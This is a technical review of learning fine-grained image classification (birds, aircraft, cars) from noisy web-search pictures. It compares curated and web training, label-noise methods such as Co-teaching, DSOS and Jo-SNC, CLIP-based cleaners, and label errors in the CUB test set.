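| | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, curated only | 77.7% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy, web only | 66.3% | 68.4% | 61.6% |
| Accuracy, web and curated | 85.7% | 88.4% | 92.4% |
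| Curated training pictures | 5,994 | 3,334 | 8,144 |
| Web training pictures | 18,388 | 13,503 | 21,448 |
| Web pictures at the 0.507 rate | 9,300 | 6,800 | 10,900 |

Training only on web images gave lower accuracy than training on curated images, by 11.4 points on birds, 16.4 on aircraft and 24.0 on cars. The gap was similar for the larger WebiNat-5089. The best ordinary network that Sun and colleagues trained on it scored 48.2%, compared with 67.3% for the best network that Van Horn and colleagues trained on the curated images of iNaturalist 2017, though the two networks differ.

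For birds, the number of images can't be the main reason the results differ, even though Sun and colleagues took at most 150 search results per class and Krause and colleagues took up to 800. Web-bird has 18,388 pictures, and on Krause's curve about 11,800 web pictures are enough to match CUB. Krause and colleagues measured that curve with their own network and Google's pictures, so it does test the quantity explanation, but only for birds. They did not test cars. For aircraft and cars, the last row of the table assumes that the bird rate applies.

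The choice of network explains part of the difference in scores. On the same curated CUB pictures, Inception-v3 scored 84.4% and VGG-16 scored 77.7%. But Sun and colleagues trained six networks on their web pictures, and none scored above 71% on any of the three sets. One of the six was B-CNN, a design for fine-grained classes. Krause and colleagues report that B-CNN scored 84.1% on both CUB and FGVC-Aircraft with curated training. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it scored 66.6% on Web-bird and 64.3% on Web-aircraft. So the gap is not specific to VGG-16. Wrong labels could still affect Inception-v3 less than those six networks, but neither study tested that.

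Wrong labels can explain some of the 24-point gap. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on cars, image-search noise at about Web-car's rate lowered accuracy by 6 points, so errors of that kind would account for at most about a quarter of the gap. Labels with the wrong model year, which Jiang's annotators probably often missed, could lower accuracy more.

The two teams also removed near-copies of test pictures very differently. Krause and colleagues removed only 2,996 pictures from their collection of bird results, while Sun and colleagues removed more than a third of theirs, probably including many good ones. This is probably not the main cause of the gap, because the gap is smallest for birds, where Sun and colleagues removed the largest share. Neither team retrained with the removed pictures put back, so the size of this effect is a guess.

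Training on unfiltered search results also worked better than training on the curated pictures on CUB, so the filter is not the explanation. Other differences in how the teams searched, such as the search engine and Krause's use of scientific names for birds, have not been tested.

The training recipe may also affect the results. Krause and colleagues chose the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the network changes at each step, by testing on pictures held out from the training set. Sun and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. Sun and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly unsure of every label. It raised ResNet-101's accuracy on all three sets but lowered ResNet-50's on birds and aircraft. One setting can therefore change the results, though nothing suggests it could change them by 24 points. Sun and colleagues name the network used in the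 curated-only runs but don't describe the recipe, so part of the gap could come from better training in those runs.

Neither study includes a run that uses Krause's network and recipe on Sun's pictures, which would show how much of the gap comes from the pictures themselves. On current evidence, a shortage of pictures probably doesn't explain the gap for birds, wrong labels explain part of the gap for cars, and the rest is unexplained.

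### How curated pictures repair a web-trained network

Across the two studies, adding web images to curated training sets raised accuracy in all seven comparisons, by 3.4 to 8.0 points. The gains for birds were almost identical, at 7.8 points on CUB for Krause and colleagues and 8.0 for Sun and colleagues.

Both teams trained on web pictures, then fine-tuned on curated ones. Sun's networks gained 19 to 31 points over web training alone, so they had learned a lot from the web pictures that their web-only scores didn't show. Krause's networks gained only 0.3 points on CUB and 1.1 on Birdsnap, but 3.6 on aircraft and 5.6 on dogs.

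Krause and colleagues offer two reasons, one of which is domain shift. FGVC-Aircraft's training and test pictures share a source and a style, unlike the pictures a web search returns. A network trained on web pictures may have learned to recognize the aircraft, but not in this style of picture. A few thousand pictures in the right style are enough to adjust it, because it already has most of the features it needs.

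The other reason is that a class in a dataset may not match its name. For example, a web page may use "Boeing 737-700" more narrowly than FGVC-Aircraft does. Curated pictures show the network how the makers of the test set divided the classes.

Some of what a network learns from a curated training set is of no use outside the test. CUB's test set mislabels some Black-hooded Orioles as Hooded Orioles, and Krause's web-trained network lost marks for not doing the same. If the CUB training pictures contain the same mistake, a network fine-tuned on them can learn to repeat it and get a higher score, even though the web-trained network's answer would be more useful to a birdwatcher.

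No experiment separates these reasons from the simpler one, that curated labels are more often right. The closest is the comparison using active-learning pictures, which annotators had checked. Training on them worked no better than training on an equal number of search results, and worse than training on the 12,000 curated dog pictures alone. This suggests that matching the test set mattered more than having fewer wrong labels, but the evidence is weak because the annotators made many mistakes on hard pictures.

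### Networks trained on billions of web pictures

Since 2021, the largest experiments in learning from web pictures have used captions instead of search terms as labels. They produce vision-language models, which are networks trained on pictures and text. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the CLIP researchers collected about 400 million picture-text pairs by looking for web pictures whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. LAION-5B, a public collection, has 5.85 billion pairs. Builders usually filter such collections because many captions don't match their pictures.

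Zero-shot classification means classifying pictures from class names alone, as CLIP can. It needs no training pictures for the task, so the score is in effect a web-only score. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, 2026) compares models' zero-shot scores with their scores after fine-tuning on curated pictures. SigLIP and CoCa are later models of the same general kind as CLIP.

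| Model | Training on the test's classes | CUB | FGVC-Aircraft | Stanford Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | none | 62.0% | 35.3% | 73.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | curated | 85.4% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | none | 71.1% | 21.3% | 95.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | curated | 81.6% | 87.4% | 96.0% |
| CoCa (ViT-L/14) | none | 70.2% | 24.6% | 92.2% |
| CoCa (ViT-L/14) | curated | 86.5% | 90.1% | 95.7% |

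On cars, SigLIP does almost as well from class names alone as after training on curated images. Web text therefore contains enough information to tell car models and years apart, and web pictures can support higher accuracy than the 61.6% that Sun and colleagues got. However, the large web collection used to train SigLIP may include some of the test pictures, since Stanford Cars came partly from Google and Bing.

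For aircraft, the same model scores 21.3% using class names and 87.4% after training on 6,667 curated pictures. A likely reason is that car adverts usually give the model and year, while aircraft captions often give only the airline or "Boeing 737". These captions are mostly correct but too general to teach a network the variants, so counting wrong labels would miss the problem.

Very small collections give very low scores. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) trained CLIP on about 3 million web pairs and got 0.8% on cars and 1.9% on aircraft. Guessing would give about 0.5% and 1%.

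Once a training set is large enough, better data seems to help more than further growth. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced FG-BMK, a benchmark of 1.01 million questions about 280,000 pictures from 13 fine-grained datasets. In an expanded version under the same title, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the image features of several large models. EVA-CLIP, trained on over 2 billion crawled image-text pairs, and InternVL, trained on 6 billion, did no better on fine-grained classes than DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected pictures. Yu, Xie and colleagues credit the selection, but DINOv2 is also trained without captions, so the comparison doesn't isolate data quality.

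The same study shows how much less accurate general models are than specialised ones. The middle column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the general models' image features.

| Test set | Chat model, fine-tuned and asked to name the class | Simple classifier on image features | Best specialised network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | 85.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 90.6% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
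| FGVC-Aircraft | 66.2% | 78.9% | 95.4% |

Such models look much better on multiple-choice tests. Qwen2.5-VL, a chat model, reached 94.8% on aircraft when choosing from a short list, while a simple classifier using its image features reached only 62.1% when choosing among all 100 variants. The difficulty also depends on how similar the options are. InternVL3, another chat model, got 90.8% of multiple-choice questions right when the options were different genera of birds, but only 61.2% when they were species of one genus. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also lost accuracy as the classes became finer.

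Datasets with billions of pictures also spread them unevenly across classes. *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how often a class appears in a model's training data and how well the model recognises it. Yu and colleagues found that the chat model LLaVA answered yes-or-no questions correctly nearly 90% of the time for some bird species and about 30% for others. After fine-tuning with equal numbers of pictures per species, it did well on all of them, so the weak species were not inherently harder to learn.

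Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, pretrained chat models on either web-scraped captions or detailed captions written by people. The detailed captions lowered accuracy on fine-grained classes by 1.6 points on average. They conclude that caption quality matters little and that the amount of pretraining matters a lot. But a detailed caption can describe a flower's petals without naming the species, so the experiment didn't test whether correct class names help. The tests covered flowers, pets, food and ImageNet, but not birds, aircraft or cars.

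Yu and colleagues retrained the part of LLaVA that connects image features to text, then measured how well a simple classifier could use the resulting features. Text naming the exact class raised accuracy over ordinary captions by 1.9 points on birds and 1.7 on cars, while longer general captions raised it by only 0.7 and 0.4.

Choosing better image-text pairs can also help, even without adding more. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) kept the web pool and training procedure fixed and changed only which pairs were used for training. The model trained on its best selection reached 40.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 30.5% for a standard filter. Most ImageNet classes are easier to tell apart than sparrow species, so the gain for fine-grained classes could be different.

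*Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* makes the strongest recent case for training on image-search results. Its subset for living things has about 10 million pictures, found by searching for the names of animals and plants. In half of the training steps, each picture was paired with its web caption, and in the other half with the search query or another name or description of the same class. Nobody checked the labels, but on iNaturalist's species the resulting model beat CLIP models trained on far more pictures.

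## Ranking noise-handling methods on web benchmarks

Networks that Sun and colleagues trained on their Bing pictures without any precautions against label noise scored 11 to 24 points lower than networks trained on curated pictures. Many researchers have tried to close this gap by changing the training procedure, without checking any labels. WebFG-496 is the main benchmark for comparing their results on fine-grained classes, and a ranking from January 2026 has 25 entries. Each method relies on an assumption about which pictures are mislabeled, and some of these assumptions work poorly for classes that look alike.

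### Two networks that check each other

Sun and colleagues compared three methods that train two networks together on the same small batches of pictures. The networks' final layers start from different random values, so the two networks make different mistakes.

Decoupling (2017) trains two networks only on the pictures for which their predictions differ. If both already classify a mislabelled Baltimore Oriole correctly, neither trains on its wrong label. The method needs no estimate of the noise rate. But the networks will often disagree on an unfamiliar picture, such as a bird of an unlisted species, and then both learn its wrong label.

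Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks together using small-loss selection. Each network ranks the batch by loss, discards a preset share with the highest losses, and passes the rest to the other network to train on. Without this exchange, a network that had begun to memorise a wrong label would keep selecting that picture for its own training. Co-teaching works if wrong labels produce high losses early in training and if the number of pictures to discard is roughly known.

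Sun and colleagues combined the two ideas in their own method, Peer-learning. For a batch of 32 pictures it works like this:

1. Both networks predict a class for every picture. Suppose they agree on 24 and disagree on 8.
2. Each network ranks the 24 agreed pictures by loss and keeps the 65% with the lowest, which is 16 pictures.
3. Each network trains on the 8 disputed pictures and on the 16 that the other network kept.

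Sun and colleagues train on all the disputed pictures. They accept the wrong labels among them because they expect many of the pictures to be hard but correctly labelled, and Co-teaching would discard those.

The share discarded in step 2 is the drop rate. It rises evenly from zero to its maximum over the first ten passes through the data, so that the networks train on as many pictures as possible before they start memorising. Sun and colleagues set the maximum at 0.35 for WebFG-496, where they had estimated a noise rate of 27% to 35% by hand count. Someone with a newly downloaded dataset has no such count and can't infer the noise rate from the labels.

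The experiments on WebiNat-5089 used a discard rate of 0.30, although about 64% of the labels had been judged wrong. Even if every discarded picture had a wrong label, 34 of the 70 left from each hundred would still be mislabeled.

### The 2021 scores

Sun and colleagues ran all three methods on the fine-grained network B-CNN, with the same settings.

| Method | Network | Birds | Aircraft | Cars | Average |
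| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | ResNet-50 | 64.4% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Plain training | VGG-19 | 67.7% | 71.0% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Plain training | B-CNN | 66.6% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Co-teaching | B-CNN | 73.9% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Decoupling | B-CNN | 70.6% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Peer-learning | B-CNN | 76.5% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 76.5% |

Peer-learning has the highest average accuracy, 10.4 points above plain training of the same network. But on aircraft, Decoupling beats it by 1.6 points, or 53 of the 3,333 test pictures. That gap is about the margin of error of a single aircraft score, so it could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that discarding high-loss pictures hurts accuracy more on aircraft, where a correctly labeled picture of a hard variant can have as high a loss as a mislabeled one.

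The network matters almost as much as the method. Plain VGG-19 beats plain ResNet-50 by nearly 7 points. That gap is about as large as the gain from adding Co-teaching to B-CNN, and twice the spread between the three methods. Sun and colleagues also applied Peer-learning to five other fine-grained architectures, and its average ranged from 75.3% to 78.2%.

The order of the networks also changes between benchmarks. On WebiNat-5089, plain ResNet-50 scored 48.2% and plain VGG-16 44.8%, the reverse of their order on WebFG-496. Peer-learning raised ResNet-50 to 54.6%, a gain of 6.3 points, so it helps at a high noise rate and with very uneven classes. Sun and colleagues give no other noise-handling score for WebiNat-5089, because one run took more than 240 hours on four graphics processors. We therefore can't tell whether Co-teaching or Decoupling would have helped more.

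### Scoring each kind of error with DSOS

The two-network methods only check whether a label looks wrong. Albert and colleagues counted errors in mini-WebVision by hand and found that most were open-set. They think this is true of web pictures in general, and that a method should treat open-set errors differently from closed-set ones. Their method, DSOS, uses one network and scores each picture from its label and the network's prediction. The score is −ln Σ ((*y* + *p*)/2)², summed over the classes, where *y* is the label written as a list of probabilities, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and *p* is the network's list of predicted probabilities.

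For a picture labelled "Hooded Oriole" and a list of 200 species, the score works out as follows.

| Network's prediction | Score | DSOS treats the label as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% Hooded Oriole | 0 | correct |
| 60% Hooded Oriole, the rest spread thinly | 0.45 | correct |
| 100% Baltimore Oriole | 0.69 | wrong, probably closed-set |
| 20% each for Hooded Oriole and four other species | 0.92 | wrong, of either kind |
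| Spread evenly over all 200 species | 1.37 | wrong, probably open-set |

The dividing line is ln 2, about 0.69, which is the score when the network assigns all its probability to one class other than the label. DSOS then fits two overlapping curves to the scores above ln 2 and uses them to estimate whether each picture is closed-set or open-set noise. For closed-set noise, it replaces the label with the network's prediction.

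The more likely a picture is to be open-set, the more DSOS flattens its label towards an equal share for every class. With Albert and colleagues' setting and 200 classes, a picture that is certainly not open-set keeps practically all of its weight on the labelled class, while one with a 75% chance of being open-set keeps about 43%. The network then learns to be unsure about pictures that are probably open-set.

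This works if the network is confident about listed classes and unsure about everything else. It would probably be unsure about a range map. But it would probably be confident that a Black-hooded Oriole is a Hooded Oriole, because the two look very similar to a network trained on only the 200 listed species, and that confident prediction gets a score near zero. The fourth row of the table shows the opposite mistake, in which a correctly labelled but difficult bird counts as wrong because the network's prediction is split among five species.

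Albert and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-100 with 20% closed-set and 20% open-set noise. They measured how well it separated each kind of picture from the rest, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score reached 92 for open-set noise and 85 for closed-set noise, compared with 81 and 87 for ordinary loss. The open-set pictures came from a different collection, so they were easier to tell apart than unlisted orioles would be.

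In the same test, plain training peaked at 63.7% accuracy and the full method at 70.5%. Of the 6.9-point gain, 3.9 points came from mixup, which blends images, and two other general adjustments to training that did not involve sorting errors. Correcting closed-set labels added 0.5 points, and flattening open-set labels added 2.5.

DSOS also trained faster on mini-WebVision, taking 18.75 hours compared with 83 for DivideMix, the method that treats high-loss pictures as unlabelled. A single DSOS network scored 77.8%, and averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks raised that to 78.8%. Comparing a one-network method with a two-network ensemble therefore favours the ensemble by about a percentage point.

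A follow-up, *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* (Albert, Arazo and colleagues, 2022), first trains a network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same picture, then looks for label errors in the features it learns. In those features, pictures of a listed class gather together and open-set pictures lie apart. On Mini-ImageNet with image-search noise, a straight-line boundary separated the two groups with less than 1% error. The separation was poorer when the open-set pictures came from a collection of scenes with less variety. The method may therefore work less well on birds, since the unlisted species that a search returns will look like each other and like the listed ones. On Mini-ImageNet with 80% image-search noise, its peak accuracy was only 0.3 points above that of DSOS.

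### Jo-SNC and its per-class thresholds

A fixed drop rate is wrong for many batches even when it matches the average noise rate. If 35% of the labels in a large set are wrong, a random batch of 32 pictures has about 11 wrong labels on average, but anywhere from 6 to 16 would be normal. Discarding 11 pictures every time leaves wrong labels in some batches and removes correctly labeled pictures from others. The noise rate also varies between classes.

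Sun and colleagues addressed both problems in 2026 with Jo-SNC, an extension of their 2021 method Jo-SRC. After five passes of plain training, it sorts the pictures in each batch:

1. **Agreement with the label.** Jo-SNC compares the network's prediction with the label on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving aside a small adjustment to the labels, a prediction of 90% for the labelled class scores about 0.95, one of 50% scores 0.69, and one of 0% scores 0. A picture counts as correct if its score exceeds the threshold for its class.
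2. **Agreement with neighbours.** A picture that fails step 1 still counts as correct if its ten nearest neighbours in the network's features all have the same label and their average score exceeds the threshold.
3. **Agreement between views.** The network also sees two randomly altered versions of each picture, for example cropped differently. For a picture that failed both earlier tests, predictions that diverge strongly between the versions mark it as open-set noise. Otherwise it counts as closed-set noise.

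The thresholds are running averages of the scores in each class, so they rise as the network improves, and users don't have to supply a noise rate. The thresholds don't estimate that rate, because some pictures will score below the average even in a class with no label errors. Only the neighbour test can recover those pictures.

Jo-SNC then trains on each group differently. It uses the correctly labeled pictures normally. For closed-set noise it uses partial-label learning, which gives each picture a short list of candidate labels instead of one. The candidates are the top 5 predictions for aircraft, and the top 10 for birds and cars, from a slowly changing average of the network's past versions. For open-set noise it uses negative learning, which teaches the network only that a picture does not show a particular class. Jo-SNC picks the class to which the averaged network gives the lowest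 probability, so this is almost always true but gives little information.

Partial-label learning suits look-alike classes in principle, because a network that can't decide between four sparrow species may still be right that the bird is one of them. But the candidate labels must include the true class, so the method fails on open-set pictures that step 3 has mistaken for closed-set ones. If a picture shows a sparrow species outside the dataset's classes and the network makes the same prediction for both views, the picture would get ten candidate labels, all wrong.

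Sun and colleagues tested the parts of Jo-SNC separately on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes count as unlisted and half of the remaining labels are switched at random. Training only on the pictures judged correct reached 56.1% accuracy, and adding special treatment for both kinds of noise raised this to 56.8%. Three more training terms raised it to 62.9%. They reward the network for giving similar answers to altered views and to neighbouring pictures, and for learning similar features from altered views. With those terms in place, the noisy pictures became more useful, and discarding either kind lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Using short lists of possible labels beat using a single corrected label by 0.9 points. Sorting errors into kinds therefore helps, but much of the improvement comes from a technique that would also help a network trained on clean labels.

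### The 2026 ranking

Sun and colleagues compared the methods again in the Jo-SNC paper, this time with ResNet-50 throughout.

| Method (year) | Birds | Aircraft | Cars | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 64.4% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 61.9% |
| Decoupling (2017) | 71.6% | 75.9% | 79.4% | 75.6% |
| Peer-learning (2021) | 75.4% | 78.6% | 82.5% | 78.8% |
| DivideMix (2020) | 74.4% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 80.4% |
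| Co-teaching (2018) | 76.7% | 79.5% | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| Jo-SRC (2021) | 81.2% | 82.7% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| PNP-soft (2022) | 81.9% | 85.5% | 90.1% | 85.9% |
| CA2C (2025) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| Jo-SNC (2026) | 82.8% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 87.1% |

PNP-soft and CA2C are the two strongest rivals. CA2C trains two networks, one with partial-label learning and the other with negative learning.

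The order of the older methods has changed since 2021. With B-CNN, Peer-learning beat Co-teaching by 3.2 points on average, but with ResNet-50, Co-teaching beats Peer-learning by 1.6. Changing the network and the recipe added about 7 points to Co-teaching and about 2 each to Peer-learning and Decoupling. Decoupling used to win on aircraft but now has the lowest aircraft score of the three. Co-teaching+, a newer version of Co-teaching restricted to the pictures on which the networks disagree, averaged 73.9%, the lowest of all 25 entries.

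The 25-point gap between plain training and Jo-SNC may partly reflect different training recipes. The plain scores match the 2021 ResNet-50 scores to within rounding, so they almost certainly come from the 2021 runs, which used an older recipe with the early layers frozen at first. Jo-SNC was trained for 120 epochs with a gradually falling learning rate. A plain network trained the same way might score well above 62%.

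Results on other datasets suggest that it would. On Food-101N, where about 20% of the labels are wrong, Jo-SNC beat plain training by 3.5 points. In Albert and colleagues' comparison on Stanford Cars with 30% image-search noise, dropout alone, which treats correct and wrong labels alike, raised the accuracy of plain training from 80.4% to 87.6%.

Still, the scores help explain why web-only training did so badly in 2021. On cars, Sun and colleagues got 61.6% from Bing pictures and 85.6% from curated ones with VGG-16. Jo-SNC gets 90.6% from the same Bing pictures with ResNet-50. A fair comparison would also need ResNet-50 trained on the curated pictures, but the web set clearly contained the information needed to recognise most of the cars. Jo-SNC does nothing specific about domain shift, so domain shift can't have caused most of the 24-point gap. The remaining explanations are wrong labels,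 the training recipe and the older network.

The group that compiled the table also built WebFG-496 and designed Peer-learning, Jo-SRC and Jo-SNC. They took most of the competing methods' scores from an earlier paper and ran the other methods with the default settings from those methods' published code, but chose Jo-SNC's settings separately for each dataset. This is common practice, and the best competing methods score within a point or so of Jo-SNC. With this procedure, though, the newest method would probably show small leads even if it were no better.

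### Detectors built on vision-language models

Apart from the follow-up to DSOS, all of these methods judge labels with a network that is learning from the same labels. A vision-language model such as CLIP has already learned from other image-text pairs, so the errors in a new web set haven't affected it. The simplest way to use CLIP is to have it choose a class name for each image and keep the image only if that choice matches its label.

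Wei and colleagues compared that rule with small-loss selection and DeFT, their own method, which learns two text prompts per class. They used CUB and switched some of the labels themselves, so they knew which were correct. Precision is the share of kept pictures with correct labels, and recall is the share of correctly labelled pictures that the rule keeps.

| Selection rule on CUB | Precision, 60% random noise | Recall | Precision, 40% picture-dependent noise | Recall |
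| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP's answer matches the label | 99.5% | 53.0% | 99.7% | 53.7% |
| Small loss, with the noise rate given | 84.1% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| DeFT | 93.9% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 97.1% |

Keeping only images whose label matches CLIP's prediction lets through very few wrong labels, but it also discards nearly half of the correctly labeled images because CLIP misclassifies those birds. The remaining images show species and poses that CLIP classifies easily, and the discarded ones are the most useful for training a fine-grained classifier. DeFT avoids this because its prompts adapt to the dataset, and unlike the small-loss rule, it doesn't require the noise rate.

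DeFT's advantage is less certain on web images. For datasets with real label errors, Wei and colleagues also required the network's predicted class to match the label, because they expected more complex errors. This stricter rule presumably lowers recall, but nobody can measure by how much without true labels. They tested DeFT on the 50-class part of WebVision, which includes some birds, but not on WebFG-496.

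Feng and colleagues use CLIP more cautiously in CLIPCleaner. A language model writes the class descriptions that CLIP compares with the pictures. A picture enters the initial training set only if its labelled class is CLIP's top choice and its loss, based on CLIP's probabilities, puts it in the low-loss group for that class.

A second network trains on that set, which gradually grows as rejected pictures are added back. If the network confidently predicts a rejected picture's original label, the picture returns with that label. If it predicts a different class with even higher confidence, the picture returns with that class as its label. CLIP never trains on the noisy set, so it can't learn the label errors in it.

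On Mini-ImageNet with image-search noise, at 32 by 32 pixels, CLIPCleaner scored 61.4% at 20% noise and 43.8% at 80%. These scores are 3.1 and 4.2 points above the best rival that Feng and colleagues list, but below the 61.6% and 45.6% that Albert and colleagues reached with their 2022 follow-up to DSOS. On Clothing1M, which has 14 garment types, CLIP classified only 39.7% of the test images correctly, and CLIPCleaner scored 73.4%, below several older methods. Using DivideMix for the second stage raised its score to 74.9%, matching the best result.

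### Selection and look-alike classes

Feng and colleagues conclude from Clothing1M that selecting clean images may not be the best strategy for fine-grained datasets. Their evidence is thin because Clothing1M has only 14 classes, its label errors are mostly closed-set, and CLIP performed poorly on its categories. Any of these could explain the result.

Wei and colleagues' experiments support the conclusion better. One of their comparison methods splits the pictures into low-loss and high-loss groups, as DivideMix does. They tested it at three levels of random noise and three of picture-dependent noise. It beat plain fine-tuning of CLIP in all six cases on CIFAR-100, but lost in all six on CUB, by 5 to 13 points, and in five on Stanford Cars. At 60% random noise on Stanford Cars, it scored 56.9%, against 71.7% for plain fine-tuning.

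The small number of pictures per class may be part of the reason. CUB has about 30 training pictures per species, so at 60% noise only about 12 are labelled correctly, and discarding a few difficult ones hurts much more than it does with CIFAR-100's 500 per class. On Web-bird, which has about 92 per species, the 2026 ranking puts DivideMix 10 points above plain training, but it uses the old score for plain training. Whether DivideMix appears to help or hurt on birds therefore depends on the dataset and on how good the plain network is. DeFT's results on CUB show that selection can work for birds if the rule distinguishes hard pictures from mislabelled ones.

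*Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest vision-language method, which fine-tunes CLIP on the noisy labels without selecting pictures. For each batch, the method measures the share of labels that match CLIP's original text-based predictions. If the share is high, the method trains on the labels alone. Otherwise, it trains on a mixture of the label and the text-based prediction, in proportions drawn at random for each batch.

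The second opinion helped more when there was more label noise. On an uneven version of Mini-ImageNet with image-search noise, it added 0.4 points at 10% noise and 3.2 points at 60%. On WebVision's 50-class subset, it added 0.1 points.

The switch is based on the assumption that a low match between the labels and CLIP's answers means bad labels, but the match can also be low because CLIP is bad at recognizing the classes. Suppose a set of everyday objects has 60% wrong labels and CLIP classifies 87% of the pictures correctly, as it does on CIFAR-10. The match would be roughly 35%. In Web-aircraft about 27% of the labels are wrong, but even a large CLIP model classifies only 35% of aircraft variants correctly, so the match would be roughly 26%. The aircraft labels would therefore look worse than the everyday-object labels, and the method would mix in CLIP answers that are wrong far more often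 than the labels are. Li and colleagues did not test their method on WebFG-496.

In their WebVision results, ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP reached 83.4%, while the older noise-handling methods they list reached at most 80.0%. Jo-SNC, starting from a ResNet-50, reached 82.3% on the same 50 classes. Switching to a better starting network, without handling label noise, improved accuracy about as much as several years of work on label noise.

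### A few trusted pictures

A few labelled pictures per class can guide training when labelling thousands is impractical. *FoPro* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) places a centre for each class at the average position of these trusted pictures in the network's features. Training pulls the web pictures of that class towards the centre, and nearby web pictures of good quality refine it. The method removes web pictures that lie far away as open-set noise. The trusted pictures come from the kind of source on which the network will be used, so they help with domain shift as well as wrong labels.

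Computing a class centre from a few trusted images assumes that they represent the whole class, which is risky for birds. If all the trusted brambling images show spring males, the centre lies among black-headed birds, and correctly labelled females and autumn birds may look like outliers. Using one image per plumage would be safer, but requires knowing how many plumages there are.

FoPro's scores don't belong in the tables above because it uses extra information that the other methods don't have. The VGG-16 that Sun and colleagues trained on web pictures and then on the full curated sets had the most extra information. It beat Jo-SNC on all three subjects, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, although it is an older network. For a builder who can afford expert labels, buying them is probably a better first step than choosing between the top entries of the ranking.

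### What one noise rate and one test set can show

A web benchmark tests each method at a single noise rate, which nobody knows exactly. Experiments at known rates show how much the ranking of methods depends on the noise rate. Albert and colleagues compared DSOS with MentorMix and other methods on Stanford Cars with image-search noise. The peak accuracies below come from a different set-up from that of the fine-tuned networks described earlier, so the plain scores are lower.

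| Noise rate | Plain training | Dropout | MentorMix | DSOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| 30% | 80.4% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| 50% | 70.6% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 43.3% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 62.4% |

Dropout ranks first of the four methods when the labels are clean, third at 30% and 50% noise, and a close second at 80%. A benchmark run only at 30% noise would rank it last among the three special methods and would not show how its rank changes with the noise level. The ranking also depends on what the images show. On Mini-ImageNet at 80% noise, dropout peaked at 49.5% accuracy, barely above plain training at 48.8%, while DSOS reached 55.3%.

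The three parts of WebFG-496 don't fill this gap, because their noise rates are all close to 30%. A method that does well on all three probably works for different subjects at that rate. WebiNat-5089 is much noisier and could test methods at higher noise rates, but a run takes so much compute that only Peer-learning and plain networks have been compared on it.

Small differences may also come from the choice of test pictures. Jo-SNC leads CA2C by 0.27 points on aircraft, which is 9 pictures out of 3,333. If exactly one of the two networks were right on 10% of the pictures, chance alone would often produce a difference of 18 pictures in either direction, and occasionally 36. The lead on birds is 16 pictures out of 5,794. On cars, the closest rival is PNP-soft, which is 0.45 points behind, or 36 pictures out of 8,041. Sun and colleagues averaged five training runs, which reduces the effect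 of chance in training but not in the choice of test pictures.

Jo-SNC beats Decoupling by 11 to 12 points on each of the three sets with the same network, far more than chance could produce. So the better recent methods reach much higher accuracy than the methods of 2017 when trained on Bing images with around 30% noise. It is still unclear which of the top three or four is best.

These scores also don't measure how a network handles images from outside the class list. DSOS trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on such images, which would be useful in a bird-identification app whose users may photograph unlisted species. CUB's test images are supposed to show only the 200 listed species, so this ability doesn't improve a network's score. Two methods could therefore tie on CUB even if one confidently misnames every unlisted bird and the other makes low-confidence predictions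 for them.

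## Faults in the curated test sets and in how they are used

Rankings on web benchmarks rest on three assumptions, none of which fully holds: the curated test labels are right, the network has never seen the test pictures, and nobody looked at the test score while choosing the network. The leads at the top of the WebFG-496 ranking are 9 to 36 test pictures, so even small faults could change the order.

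### Wrong labels in CUB

Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, had experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology check every picture in CUB. They found 494 wrong labels among 11,788, a little over 4%. In 252 cases the bird belongs to a species outside CUB's 200, like the Black-hooded Orioles that Krause and colleagues found under "Hooded Oriole". In the other 242 it belongs to another of the 200 species.

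Crowd workers had approved all of these pictures, but they have trouble naming birds that look alike. When Van Horn and colleagues asked workers to pick a sparrow's name from 37 options, the pooled answer of ten workers was wrong more than 30% of the time. A single answer from an experienced birdwatcher was more accurate than the pooled one.

Of the errors on the experts' list, 262 are among the 5,794 test pictures, so a network that named every bird correctly would score only 95.5%. The best specialised network scores 93.1%, which is 2.4 points below that ceiling rather than 6.9. Krause and colleagues quote an estimate of 95.6% for human experts on CUB, which they take from the 2015 study. That study puts CUB's label error rate at 4.4%. Since the two figures add up to 100%, the 95.6% probably describes the quality of the labels, not the skill of the experts.

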